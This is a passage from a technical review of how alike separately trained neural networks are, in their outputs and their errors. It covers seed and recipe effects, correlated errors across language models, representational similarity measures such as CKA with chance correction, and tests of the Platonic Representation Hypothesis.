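In the table, disagreement was lower than error on both ImageNet (15.2% against 24.0%) and iNaturalist (27.0% against 39.0%). A developer who relied on disagreement would have underestimated the error rate on ImageNet by more than a third. The gap may be partly because the networks that Jiang and colleagues studied fitted nearly all of their training images, which standard ImageNet networks usually don't.

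Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the method is circular. Checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels, and with labels one can measure the error directly. Without them, one has to assume that calibration carries over from labeled data. Kirsch and Gal found that calibration gets worse as disagreement rises, even on familiar data, so the estimate is least reliable where a warning would be most useful. Jiang and colleagues added the circularity to their paper as a caveat. Disagreement is still an easy way to compare similar training recipes on data for which somebody has already confirmed calibration, but low disagreement doesn't guarantee that a model is accurate.

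### Language models that differ only in seed

Van der Wal and colleagues gave the PolyPythias multiple-choice tests at many points in training. At each of the five model sizes, they computed the kappa between the answers of seed 0 and those of each other seed. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end.

Agreement was thus highest early in training, before most of the improvement in accuracy. Earlier research found that language models at this stage rely mainly on how common each word is, and all ten runs learn nearly the same word frequencies from the same text. The runs differ more once they begin to use context.

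The models kept changing during the later plateau. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared each model's answers with its own final ones. This kappa was about 0.5 from step 1,000 to step 10,000 and then rose for the rest of training. Each run was settling on its own answers without getting closer to seed 0's.

Each size had ten runs, and two of the 410-million-weight models, seeds 3 and 4, had accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on some tests. They were also the only runs whose loss suddenly jumped during training. Averaging over seeds can hide such outliers, and a comparison that happened to use one of them would misrepresent the training recipe.

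Fehlauer and colleagues followed five of the ten seeds at each size, using the divergence between their probabilities for the next token. They measured it on 4,662 tokens of text that the models had not trained on, and found four phases:

- Until about step 16, all models give every token nearly the same probability, and the divergence between seeds barely changes.
- From step 16 to 256, the seeds quickly become more alike as they learn how common each token is.
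- From step 256 to 2,000, they quickly move apart as they start to use context.
- After step 2,000, they slowly draw together again, and larger models do so faster.

The models' predictions of real text improved throughout, including in the third phase. Two models can both improve while their predictions become less alike. Suppose the next word in a sentence about a lake is "heron". At first the models make similar predictions, and both give "heron" almost no probability. Later both give it 10%, which is an improvement, but one gives 60% to "duck" and the other gives 60% to "goose".

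In the last phase, convergence clearly depended on model size. The smallest models hardly converged, and finished with about as much divergence between seeds as before training. By the end, models trained from different seeds gave similar probabilities for common tokens and for grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they differed more than before training. Because ordinary text consists mostly of common words, an average over it makes two models look more alike than they are on the words that carry much of the content.

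The same late phases appeared in a test of grammar and in MultiBERT, a set of BERT models trained with different random seeds, so they aren't limited to one family of models. However, MultiBERT has no saved models from before step 20,000, so we can't use it to confirm the early phases.

In the divergence results, the larger models' probabilities kept getting closer after agreement between their answers had levelled off at a kappa of 0.5. This can happen because probabilities can move closer without changing either model's choice. If one model's probability for an answer falls from 80% to 70% and another's rises from 20% to 30%, the two models still choose differently. The tests also differ in content, because multiple-choice questions depend heavily on nouns and verbs.

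All of these models are small, with at most 410 million weights. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues trained ten Llama-2-7B models, with seven billion weights each, from different seeds on 210 billion tokens. The models saved during those runs are not public, so outsiders can't trace the four phases in them. If agreement between seeds kept rising with model size, these models would agree more closely than the PolyPythias do. But the trend has been observed only over a 30-fold range of sizes, and a 7-billion-weight model is 17 times larger than the top of that range. A much larger model also learns many more rare facts on which seeds could differ.

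### Changing the recipe

*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) examined how much difference a new recipe makes beyond that of a new seed. It compared a standard ResNet-50 with dozens of other ImageNet classifiers, all with accuracies between 74% and 78% so that differences in accuracy could not explain the results. For each pair, it counted the images that exactly one model got right. If errors were unrelated, that would be about 36% of images. The kappas below follow from the paper's counts and the models' accuracies.

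| Difference from the ResNet-50 | Images that only one model gets right | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 8.5% | 0.77 |
| Training settings | 8.5–11.3% | 0.70–0.76 |
| Architecture | 10.3–14.7% | 0.60–0.71 |
| Training objective | 12.5–12.8% | 0.65–0.66 |
| Training data | 12.5–23.0% | 0.37–0.65 |

The seed accounts for most of the difference in the first four rows. A second ResNet-50 trained with a different seed differed from the first on 8.5% of images, and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the least similar architecture, differed on 14.7%. Some changes in settings had no visible effect beyond that of the seed.

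Only models trained on new data raised the figure far above the noise floor. The two highest values, 21.4% and 23.0%, came from CLIP and ALIGN, which learned from images and their captions on the web and then classified ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet labels. Their objective and architecture also differed, so the data may not explain the whole effect. Changes are combined like this throughout the table, because a new architecture generally needs new settings and a new dataset often comes with a new objective. A model that kept ordinary labels but trained first on a larger set of photographs differed on only 12.5% of images, no more than many of the models with new architectures.

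Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also averaged the outputs of each pair to test whether these differences were useful. Combining the ResNet-50 with a ResNet-50 trained from another seed gave 77.3% accuracy, about one percentage point better than either alone. Combining it with ALIGN gave 83.4%, although ALIGN alone reached 75.5%. A version of CLIP was better than the ResNet-50 at recognising man-made things and worse at recognising nature, whereas networks that differed only in architecture showed no such division by subject.

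Geirhos and colleagues found similarly close agreement between architectures. They compared 16 ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, the type that includes ResNets. The pair that agreed most, with a kappa of 0.79, came from different families and had 18 and 121 layers. That kappa comes from 160 line drawings, which are unlike the training photographs, so it is not directly comparable to the kappas in the table.

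Two networks of quite different design made more similar mistakes than pairs of people did, on average, on images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. A ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, had an error consistency of 0.71, while pairs of people averaged 0.33. The ResNet-50 scored only 0.07 with people. The networks' shared training data is an obvious possible cause of their similarity, but this experiment didn't vary it.

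### Drawing a new sample of training data

A developer who retrains a model often has new data of the same kind. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied this case on nine chemistry benchmarks, in which small networks predict properties of molecules and materials. They simulated new data by bootstrapping, which means drawing examples at random from the training set and putting each one back before the next draw. Each new set is as large as the original but repeats some examples and omits others. Two such sets share about 40% of the original examples.

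Ten networks were trained per benchmark, each on its own bootstrap sample. Any two networks for the same benchmark differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they predicted different classes for 8.0% to 21.8% of test items. On one drug-activity benchmark, accuracy differed by 1.8 points, while 16.1% of the predictions changed. A laboratory that used such predictions to choose which molecules to make would get a noticeably different list after retraining.

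Each network also had its own training seed, so these rates combine the effects of the seed and the data. Averaging five networks that differ only in seed should remove much of the seed's effect, but it didn't consistently lower the rate, and neither did two other methods that work on a fixed sample. The effects of these three methods ranged from a 22% reduction to a 13% increase. Averaging networks trained on different bootstrap samples lowered the rate by 40% to 54% on every benchmark. Most of the instability in these experiments therefore seems to have come from the sample.

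On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that using separate training data had only a slightly larger effect, relative to test error, than changing the seed. Training set size may explain the difference. The chemistry training sets contained between 304 and 4,658 examples, while half of CIFAR-10's training set contains 25,000. With only a few hundred examples, a few unusual molecules can shift the boundary between two classes.

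The chemistry results are another reason to be cautious about using disagreement to estimate error. Prastalo and Jablonka report that disagreement was roughly half to three-quarters of the error rate on all nine benchmarks.

### Language models from different makers

Language models from different companies fail in similar ways much more often than chance predicts, even though the companies use different data, architectures and training methods. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

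On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choice among them would give 33%. On a leaderboard from the company HuggingFace, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict.

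Sharing a maker or base architecture explains only a small part of this agreement. On HELM, Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, and that a shared maker adds only 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, a shared maker adds about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8. Agreement on wrong answers also tends to rise with accuracy, by about 5.5 points on HELM for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy.

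Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 stood out for giving the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which made up 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. For comparison, two runs of the same CIFAR-10 training recipe that differ only in seed give the same answer on about 78% of the images both get wrong.

Agreement above the chance level doesn't prove that two models reason alike. Random choice is a weak baseline, because question writers include wrong options meant to be tempting, and some would mislead almost any reader. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error. This could account for part of the link with accuracy, since mistakes in the key make up a larger share of a better model's "errors". For many uses the cause doesn't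 matter, because when models vote on an answer, three that choose the same wrong option can outvote the right one whatever their reason for choosing it.

The leaderboards also can't separate the effect of the maker from that of the seed, because each model on them normally comes from one training run. The kappa of 0.5 between PolyPythias seeds doesn't resolve this, because it covers all answers, not only joint errors, and the models are far smaller than most commercial ones.

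Shared errors can inflate scores when one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues scored models using the answers of the most accurate model from each of several companies as the key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Choosing a judge from another company therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, so the judge's scores still need checking against questions with known answers.

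One study simulated hiring by having 20 language models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. Each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview.

Not all of that exclusion comes from shared errors. Careful human recruiters would also tend to reject the same unsuitable applicants, so the comparison with random ranking overstates the effect of shared errors. Kim and colleagues also compared the models' ratings with human ones and found strongly correlated deviations. The multiple-choice results are firmer evidence, because the rating comparison subtracts the same human rating from both models' ratings, and an error in that rating moves both deviations together even when the models' own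 errors are unrelated.

### Answers in free text

When models write freely, they rarely produce exactly the same text, so disagreement as defined above would be close to 100% for almost any pair. Researchers instead score how similar the texts are, and they need a comparison group to interpret the scores. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whose work Kim and colleagues discuss, used people as that group and found that on creative tasks, answers from different language models resembled one another much more than answers from different people did.

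Repeated answers from a single model can also be less varied than human writing. In a 2024 study cited by Kim and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that a model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from. Changing the prompt or raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, didn't solve the problem, and the problem was worse in models fine-tuned on human preferences. Many companies use that kind of fine-tuning, so it could make their models more alike as well as less varied, but comparing finished models can't separate its effect from that of overlapping training text. Even when models produce similar content, their wording can differ, and a classifier can often use those differences to tell which model wrote a text.

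## Comparing internal representations

Two networks can give the same answers and still process their inputs differently. To compare their hidden layers, an experimenter runs the same n inputs through both networks, picks a layer in each, and puts its activations in a table with one row per input and one column per unit. The two tables, X and Y, must have matching rows but can have different numbers of columns. The experimenter subtracts each column's average, so that only differences between inputs count, and then computes a score for how similar the tables are.

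Researchers also have to choose what each row represents. A convolutional layer applies the same units at many positions in an image. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to handle this, which are to treat each position as a separate row or to place all positions side by side as extra columns. The second method makes the table very wide, with 16,384 columns for 16 units on a 32-by-32 grid. In a language model, a row can hold the vector for one token, the vector for a text's last token, or the average of the text's token vectors.

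### Which differences a score ignores

Hidden units have no fixed order, so any usable similarity score must stay the same when the units are reordered. Scores differ in which other transformations leave them unchanged. Rotating or reflecting a representation mixes the units but preserves the distances between the representations of different inputs. A general invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others.

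One argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that a suitable change to the next layer's weights can cancel the map and leave the output unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) gives two arguments against ignoring them. First, when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a linear map can turn almost any arrangement of those inputs into any other, so a score that ignores such maps can't distinguish one network from another. Second, the amount of variation along each direction carries information. Separately trained networks develop similar directions of large variation, and stretching the inputs changes how gradient descent learns.

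Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same score after any invertible linear map of either representation. It finds a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations, ρᵢ. Before applying CCA, SVCCA drops the directions with little variance, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the total. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, 2018) introduced PWCCA, which gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original layer.

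Procrustes distance rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two networks arrange the inputs relative to one another. Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the k inputs closest to each input. If three of an input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks, that input contributes 0.3 to the average.

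| Score | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | Σρᵢ / p | Any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | Σρᵢ / p, after dropping small directions | Rotation and uniform scaling; other linear maps only if the same directions survive the first step |
| PWCCA | Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ | Reordering and uniform scaling |
| Procrustes (squared distance) | ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗ | Rotation; also uniform scaling if both tables are first scaled to size 1 |
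| Linear CKA | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Σᵢ #(Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ) / nk | Anything that leaves each input's k nearest inputs the same |

Here p is the number of correlations, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much the table stretches each of its main directions. The weight αᵢ is the sum of the absolute values of the dot products between the i-th weighted sum and X's columns. Nᵢ and Mᵢ are the sets of input i's nearest neighbours in the two networks. "Rotation" includes reflection.

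For a small example of CKA, suppose each layer has one unit, which gives three inputs the values (−1, 0, 1) in one network and (−1, 1, 0) in the other. Both lists already average zero. YᵀX is (−1)(−1) + (1)(0) + (0)(1) = 1, while XᵀX and YᵀY are both 2, so

CKA = 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25.

With one unit per layer, CKA is just the squared correlation, here 0.5². There is an equivalent calculation that works for layers of any width. For each network, multiply every input's vector by every other input's vector, and by itself, to get a table of dot products:

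| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 with inputs 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| Input 2 with inputs 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| Input 3 with inputs 1, 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables. Only one entry, input 1's product with itself, is nonzero in both, so the similarity is again 1/(2 × 2).

### What the scores showed for different seeds

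The first results were mixed. Raghu and colleagues trained two small networks from different random weights to compute four simple functions of one number. The most active units in the two networks behaved quite differently, but the leading SVCCA directions were almost identical apart from their sign. For image classifiers, however, Kornblith and colleagues describe the SVCCA work and a 2018 study by Wang and colleagues as suggesting that the intermediate layers of separately trained networks have little in common. Using PWCCA, Morcos found that networks that generalised well were more alike than those that had memorised their training examples. Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of the training steps) formed distinct clusters.

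Kornblith and colleagues doubted the scores and devised a test. They trained ten copies of a small CIFAR-10 classifier from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they found the layer of another that scored as most similar, and counted how often the two were at the same depth. Guessing among the nine layers would be right about 11% of the time.

Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the better of two versions of SVCCA, 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for mean CCA. Mean CCA did much worse than guessing, so it must have consistently given certain wrong layers higher scores. The layers therefore clearly corresponded, but the earlier measures had failed to detect it.

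CCA did much better on Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers to match. Linear CKA matched the sublayers correctly 74% to 96% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer they took the vectors, and a version of CCA that averages the squared correlations did so 88% to 95% of the time. All the sublayers had the same width, and the comparison used 75,804 tokens, so the data matrices had far more rows than columns. CKA's large advantage on image classifiers may therefore not carry over to other networks.

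The test also can't show how much two matching layers have in common, only that they resemble each other more than they resemble other layers. In the CIFAR-10 classifiers, what matching layers shared was mainly the directions in which their activations varied most. In the last layer before the class scores, which has 64 units, the shared part had only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had early layers similar to those of networks trained on CIFAR-100, but their late layers differed.

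### Seeds of language models

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compared BERT models pretrained with different seeds and found that how similar their layers appeared depended on the measure. According to PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model. According to CKA, the two versions of layer 7 were closer to each other than either was to layers 4 or 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance fell between the two and distinguished layers only when they were four or five layers apart.

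Another approach is to test what information a representation contains. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the PolyPythias to identify parts of speech, names, sentiment and four other properties of text. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input. At a given model size, the probes' scores were similar across seeds throughout the models' training. The scores began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. Similar scores mean that the same information is about equally easy to extract from models trained with different seeds, but it could be arranged differently in each model.

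*Logic Before Language* (2026) computed CKA between every pair of layers within a language model, separately for each of three seeds. The three resulting patterns of layer similarity had correlations above 0.99. This is weaker evidence of similar representations than it looks, because the paper never compared a layer in one seed directly with a layer in another, and many networks would show a pattern in which neighbouring layers are similar and distant ones are not. The three runs also seem to have started from the same partly trained layers, which would mean they were not trained independently.

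### How the scores mislead

CKA gives each direction a weight that depends on its variance, so a few large directions can determine the result. Suppose a layer has one direction with variance 100 and fifty with variance 1. Deleting all fifty small directions removes a third of the total variance, but the CKA between the original and what remains is

100² / (√(100² + 50 × 1²) × 100) ≈ 0.998.

Ding and colleagues tested this by deleting directions from the last layer of a BERT model, smallest first. They used the distance between models trained from two different seeds as each measure's noise floor. CKA distance did not exceed its noise floor until 97% of the directions were gone. By then, a probe's accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes distance exceeded its noise floor when about 85% of the directions were gone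 and probe accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA distance did so at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

A single unusual input can have the same effect as a large direction. If the three-input example gains a fourth input that both networks place at 20, the centred values become (−6, −5, −4, 15) and (−6, −4, −5, 15). CKA rises from 0.25 to 0.99, even though the networks still arrange the first three inputs as differently as before. Recomputing CKA without the inputs that have the largest vectors is therefore a useful check.

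CKA can also fall when the network's function hasn't changed. For example, rewriting |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) as 100·relu(0.01x) + relu(−x) makes the first hidden unit 100 times smaller. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the CKA between the original and rescaled hidden layers is only 0.82. Mean CCA is 1, because rescaling a unit doesn't affect it.

CKA can also change substantially in larger networks without a corresponding change in function, as a 2023 study cited in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning* (2026) found. The 2026 paper also reports an attempt to make representations of different subjects more alike by rewarding high CKA during training. CKA rose on the training batches, but as the reward grew, agreement on held-out data about which inputs were similar fell slightly, from 0.153 to 0.135 on a correlation scale. High CKA is weaker evidence of similarity when a network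 has been trained to achieve it.

Since the scores disagree, Ding and colleagues checked them against behaviour. In each group of representations, they took the most accurate one as a reference and tested whether representations further from it by a given score also differed more in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations between distance and accuracy difference, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

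| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and seed | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Deleted directions and seed | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
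| Image classifier seed | Corrupted photographs | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

No score was best in every row, but Procrustes distance was always close to the best in the first three. The last four rows use test inputs unlike the training data. HANS, for example, is a set of sentence pairs on which the fine-tuned models' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The scores partly predicted these differences in accuracy, even though they were computed only from representations of sentences similar to the training data.

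This result complicates the layer-matching test, in which a score does better if it treats seeds as alike. Some differences between seeds matter, and PWCCA, which did badly at matching layers, tracked the HANS results best. However, the correlations lower in the table are near zero, so no score there could be used to tell which seeds would do badly.

ReSi, a 2025 benchmark by Klabunde and others, compares measures of representational similarity. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) cites it, along with several other evaluations, for the point that different measures can lead to qualitatively different conclusions. Reporting two or three scores with different invariances, such as CKA, Procrustes distance and nearest-neighbour overlap, at least makes these disagreements visible.

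### Correcting for chance similarity

Wide layers can have high CKA even when they are unrelated. Suppose both layers have d units, and every unit's values on n inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1. Gröger and colleagues show that each sample covariance between a unit in one layer and a unit in the other is zero on average, but its average square is 1/(n − 1). There are d² of these covariances, so their squares add up to about d²/n.

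To get CKA, we divide by the corresponding total within each layer. There, the d variances contribute about d and chance covariances add about d²/n. For unrelated layers, then,

CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n).

The chance level is 0.09 with a tenth as many units as inputs, 0.5 with equal numbers, and 0.89 with eight times as many units as inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) points out that REEF, a method for tracing where a language model came from, compares models on only 200 inputs. With that many inputs, the formula gives a chance level of 0.95 for layers with 4,096 units. Real layers usually have lower chance levels than the formula gives, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, which makes the effective d smaller.

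The effect occurs because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so almost every large entry in the tables is the dot product of an input's vector with itself. Those entries are large in both tables, whatever the networks have learned. A corrected version, called debiased or unbiased CKA, leaves them out and adjusts the rest. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* found that this largely removed the similarity between random representations.

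Scores can also be inflated when two layers really are similar. Gröger et al. prove that if the true CKA is, for example, 0.25, the measured value can still approach 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed. This casts some doubt on the finding by Morcos et al. and Kornblith et al. that wider networks learn more similar representations. Some of the increase could come from the scores themselves, since PWCCA also approaches its maximum once there are as many units as inputs.

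Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level, k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. With k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 inputs, it is just under 0.01.

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction, null calibration, that works for any of these scores:

1. Compute the score for the two tables as usual.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each input's vector in one network is paired with a random input's vector in the other, and compute the score again. Both layers keep their width and variances, but any real correspondence is gone.
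3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The experiments used 200 shuffles.
4. Put the original score and the shuffled ones in order, and take the value 95% of the way up as the zero point, τ. With 201 scores, this is the 191st from the bottom.
5. If the original score s is no higher than τ, report 0. Otherwise report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), which keeps a perfect score at 1.

If the raw CKA is 0.60 and τ is 0.52, the calibrated score is 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17. When two layers are unrelated, the procedure gives a score above zero at most 5% of the time.

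Many studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, and the highest of 576 chance scores will be higher than a typical one. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling once, applying the same shuffle to every layer of the second network, recomputing all 576 scores and keeping the maximum. Repeating this gives a set of chance maxima that can be used to set the zero point. Calibrating each pair separately before taking the maximum isn't enough, because Gröger and colleagues found in simulations with unrelated random layers that maxima calculated that way still rose with the number of layers.

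The shuffle is valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. If several rows come from the same document or video, the experimenter has to shuffle them in blocks, or the zero point may be wrong.

Calibrating similarity scores against a random shuffle can change conclusions. Across pairs of image and language models, it removed most of the rise in CKA with model size but left the rise in nearest-neighbour overlap almost intact. For two seeds of one recipe, scoring above the shuffle is an easy test, since any two networks that have learned the same task should pass it. The distance between seeds remains the right noise floor for comparing recipes.

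### What a high score implies about outputs

Two networks can have identical hidden layers and different outputs. For example, both might have the hidden units relu(x) and relu(−x), but one adds them to output |x|, while the other subtracts the second from the first to output x. The hidden layers have a CKA of 1, but the outputs differ for every negative input. Either network could compute the other's function with a new output layer.

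*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines two representations as similar if a chosen kind of map, such as a rotation with scaling, can reconstruct each from the other. The score is the share of variance that the map explains in the worse of the two directions. Allowing a more flexible kind of map can raise the score but never lower it, so two layers may look different when only rotations are allowed and nearly identical when any linear map is.

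They measure functional similarity by stitching, which sends one network's representation through a small trained layer into the rest of a second network. They divide the resulting accuracy by the second network's normal accuracy, and again take the worse of the two directions. They prove that if each representation can be reconstructed perfectly from the other, and the permitted maps can be combined, then both are equally usable for any task that depends only on the input.

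Two classifiers can give the same answers even though their internal representations differ. For example, both may keep the information needed to recognise a cat, while only one also keeps the colour of the background, which doesn't affect the answer.

In experiments on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, the chance that stitching preserved more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1 as the reconstruction score did. Many pairs with low scores also preserved that much accuracy, so a low score is poor evidence that two networks perform differently.

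The proof concerns the reconstruction score, so applying it to CKA depends on how closely the two are related. They were closely related in fully connected networks, where CKA accounted for about 94% of the variation in the reconstruction score when the maps were rotations with scaling, compared with 65% for SVCCA. Almudévar and Ortega did not test CKA this way on convolutional networks, and they studied no Transformers or language models. The proof also requires perfect reconstruction, and CKA can be as high as 0.998 even when fifty directions have been lost, as in the example above.

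Even a perfect reconstruction score wouldn't guarantee that two networks give the same answers, because stitching measures only accuracy, and only after someone has trained a connecting layer. Kwok and colleagues note that a high score also doesn't mean that averaging the networks' weights will work, because weight averaging depends on the order of the units and the scores don't.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models, or 91 pairs, using CKA and the overlap between each problem's five nearest neighbours. It found that models could have similar representations but disagree in their reasoning. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), which used CKA to compare language models trained on artificial grammars with 30 different seeds, cautions that a high value doesn't show which features the models share.

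## Testing whether better models converge on one representation

Networks that differ only in their random seed share their data, architecture and objective, so some internal similarity between them is unsurprising. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) goes much further, proposing that networks with different training data, objectives and even modalities (kinds of data, such as images and text) are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world, and better models recover more of that world.

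### What the hypothesis claims

Huh and colleagues describe a representation by the table of dot products between its vectors for different inputs, the same table that CKA compares. Under their hypothesis, two networks have converged if their tables match, even if one network's vectors are a reordered or rotated version of the other's.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect better models to converge on one representation. A representation that serves many tasks has to meet more constraints than one that serves a few, so fewer representations qualify. A larger network can express more functions, so if a best representation exists, two large networks are more likely to come close to it than two small ones. Training also tends to favour simple solutions. Huh and colleagues expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks, which would keep those networks from using their extra capacity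 to fit the same data in different, more complicated ways.

These are reasons to expect fewer solutions, but they don't identify the solution. For that, Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world of separate events, in which each photograph or sentence records exactly one event and loses nothing. They consider contrastive learners, which train by telling observations that occurred close together from observations paired at random. Such a learner does best when the dot product of two representations equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

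PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b close together. If each makes up 10% of observations and they are unrelated, P(a, b) is 1%. If P(a, b) is 4% instead, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.4. In the idealised world, a photograph of an event is exactly as common as the sentence about it. A vision learner and a language learner therefore learn the same table of dot products, apart from a constant.

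Real captions leave out most of a picture, and a sentence such as "I believe in the freedom of speech" has no obvious picture. Huh and colleagues therefore suggest that the information two modalities share may limit how similar their representations become. Another cause of convergence they mention is that developers tend to want human-like systems and build them for the same hardware.

Some critics accept that models develop similar representations but dispute what those representations are said to converge to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similar internal structure doesn't determine what an internal state represents. If a state responds to dogs, and also to horses in bad light,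 its correlation with dogs alone doesn't make it a representation of dogs. They think the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. The experiments below can test only this weaker claim.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models by measuring how much each image's ten nearest neighbours, out of 1,000 photographs, overlapped between two models. They grouped the models by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve. Models that solved more tasks had more similar representations. But the weaker models may also have had more varied training data, because 56 of the 78 had each learned from a special collection of images, some of them computer-generated.

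The better-known experiment compared vision models, which processed 1,024 Wikipedia images, with language models, which processed the images' captions. The experimenters computed the ten-neighbour overlap for every pair of layers and kept the highest value.

This overlap rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text, but it reached only 0.16. Even in the best case, an average of fewer than two of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption. Chance would give about 0.01, so the models clearly share something. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

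The result also depends on how the researchers measured it. They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argue that an item's nearest neighbours matter more than exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The signal was clear when they averaged a caption's token vectors, but not when they used only the last token's vector.

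### Correcting the trend for chance

Larger models have more and wider layers, both of which raise CKA by chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with null calibration, which uses shuffled inputs to set the zero point of a score. They tested 12 language models against 17 vision models (204 pairs) and correlated each score with the language models' ability. Calibration lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

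A version of CKA that counts only very close inputs showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart the inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because matching every distance would also match every neighbourhood.

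*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that the calibration can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the highest score over all pairs of layers. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level for every pair, but the chance level of CKA is higher for layers whose variance spreads over more directions. The layers that set the zero point may therefore not be the layers that match best.

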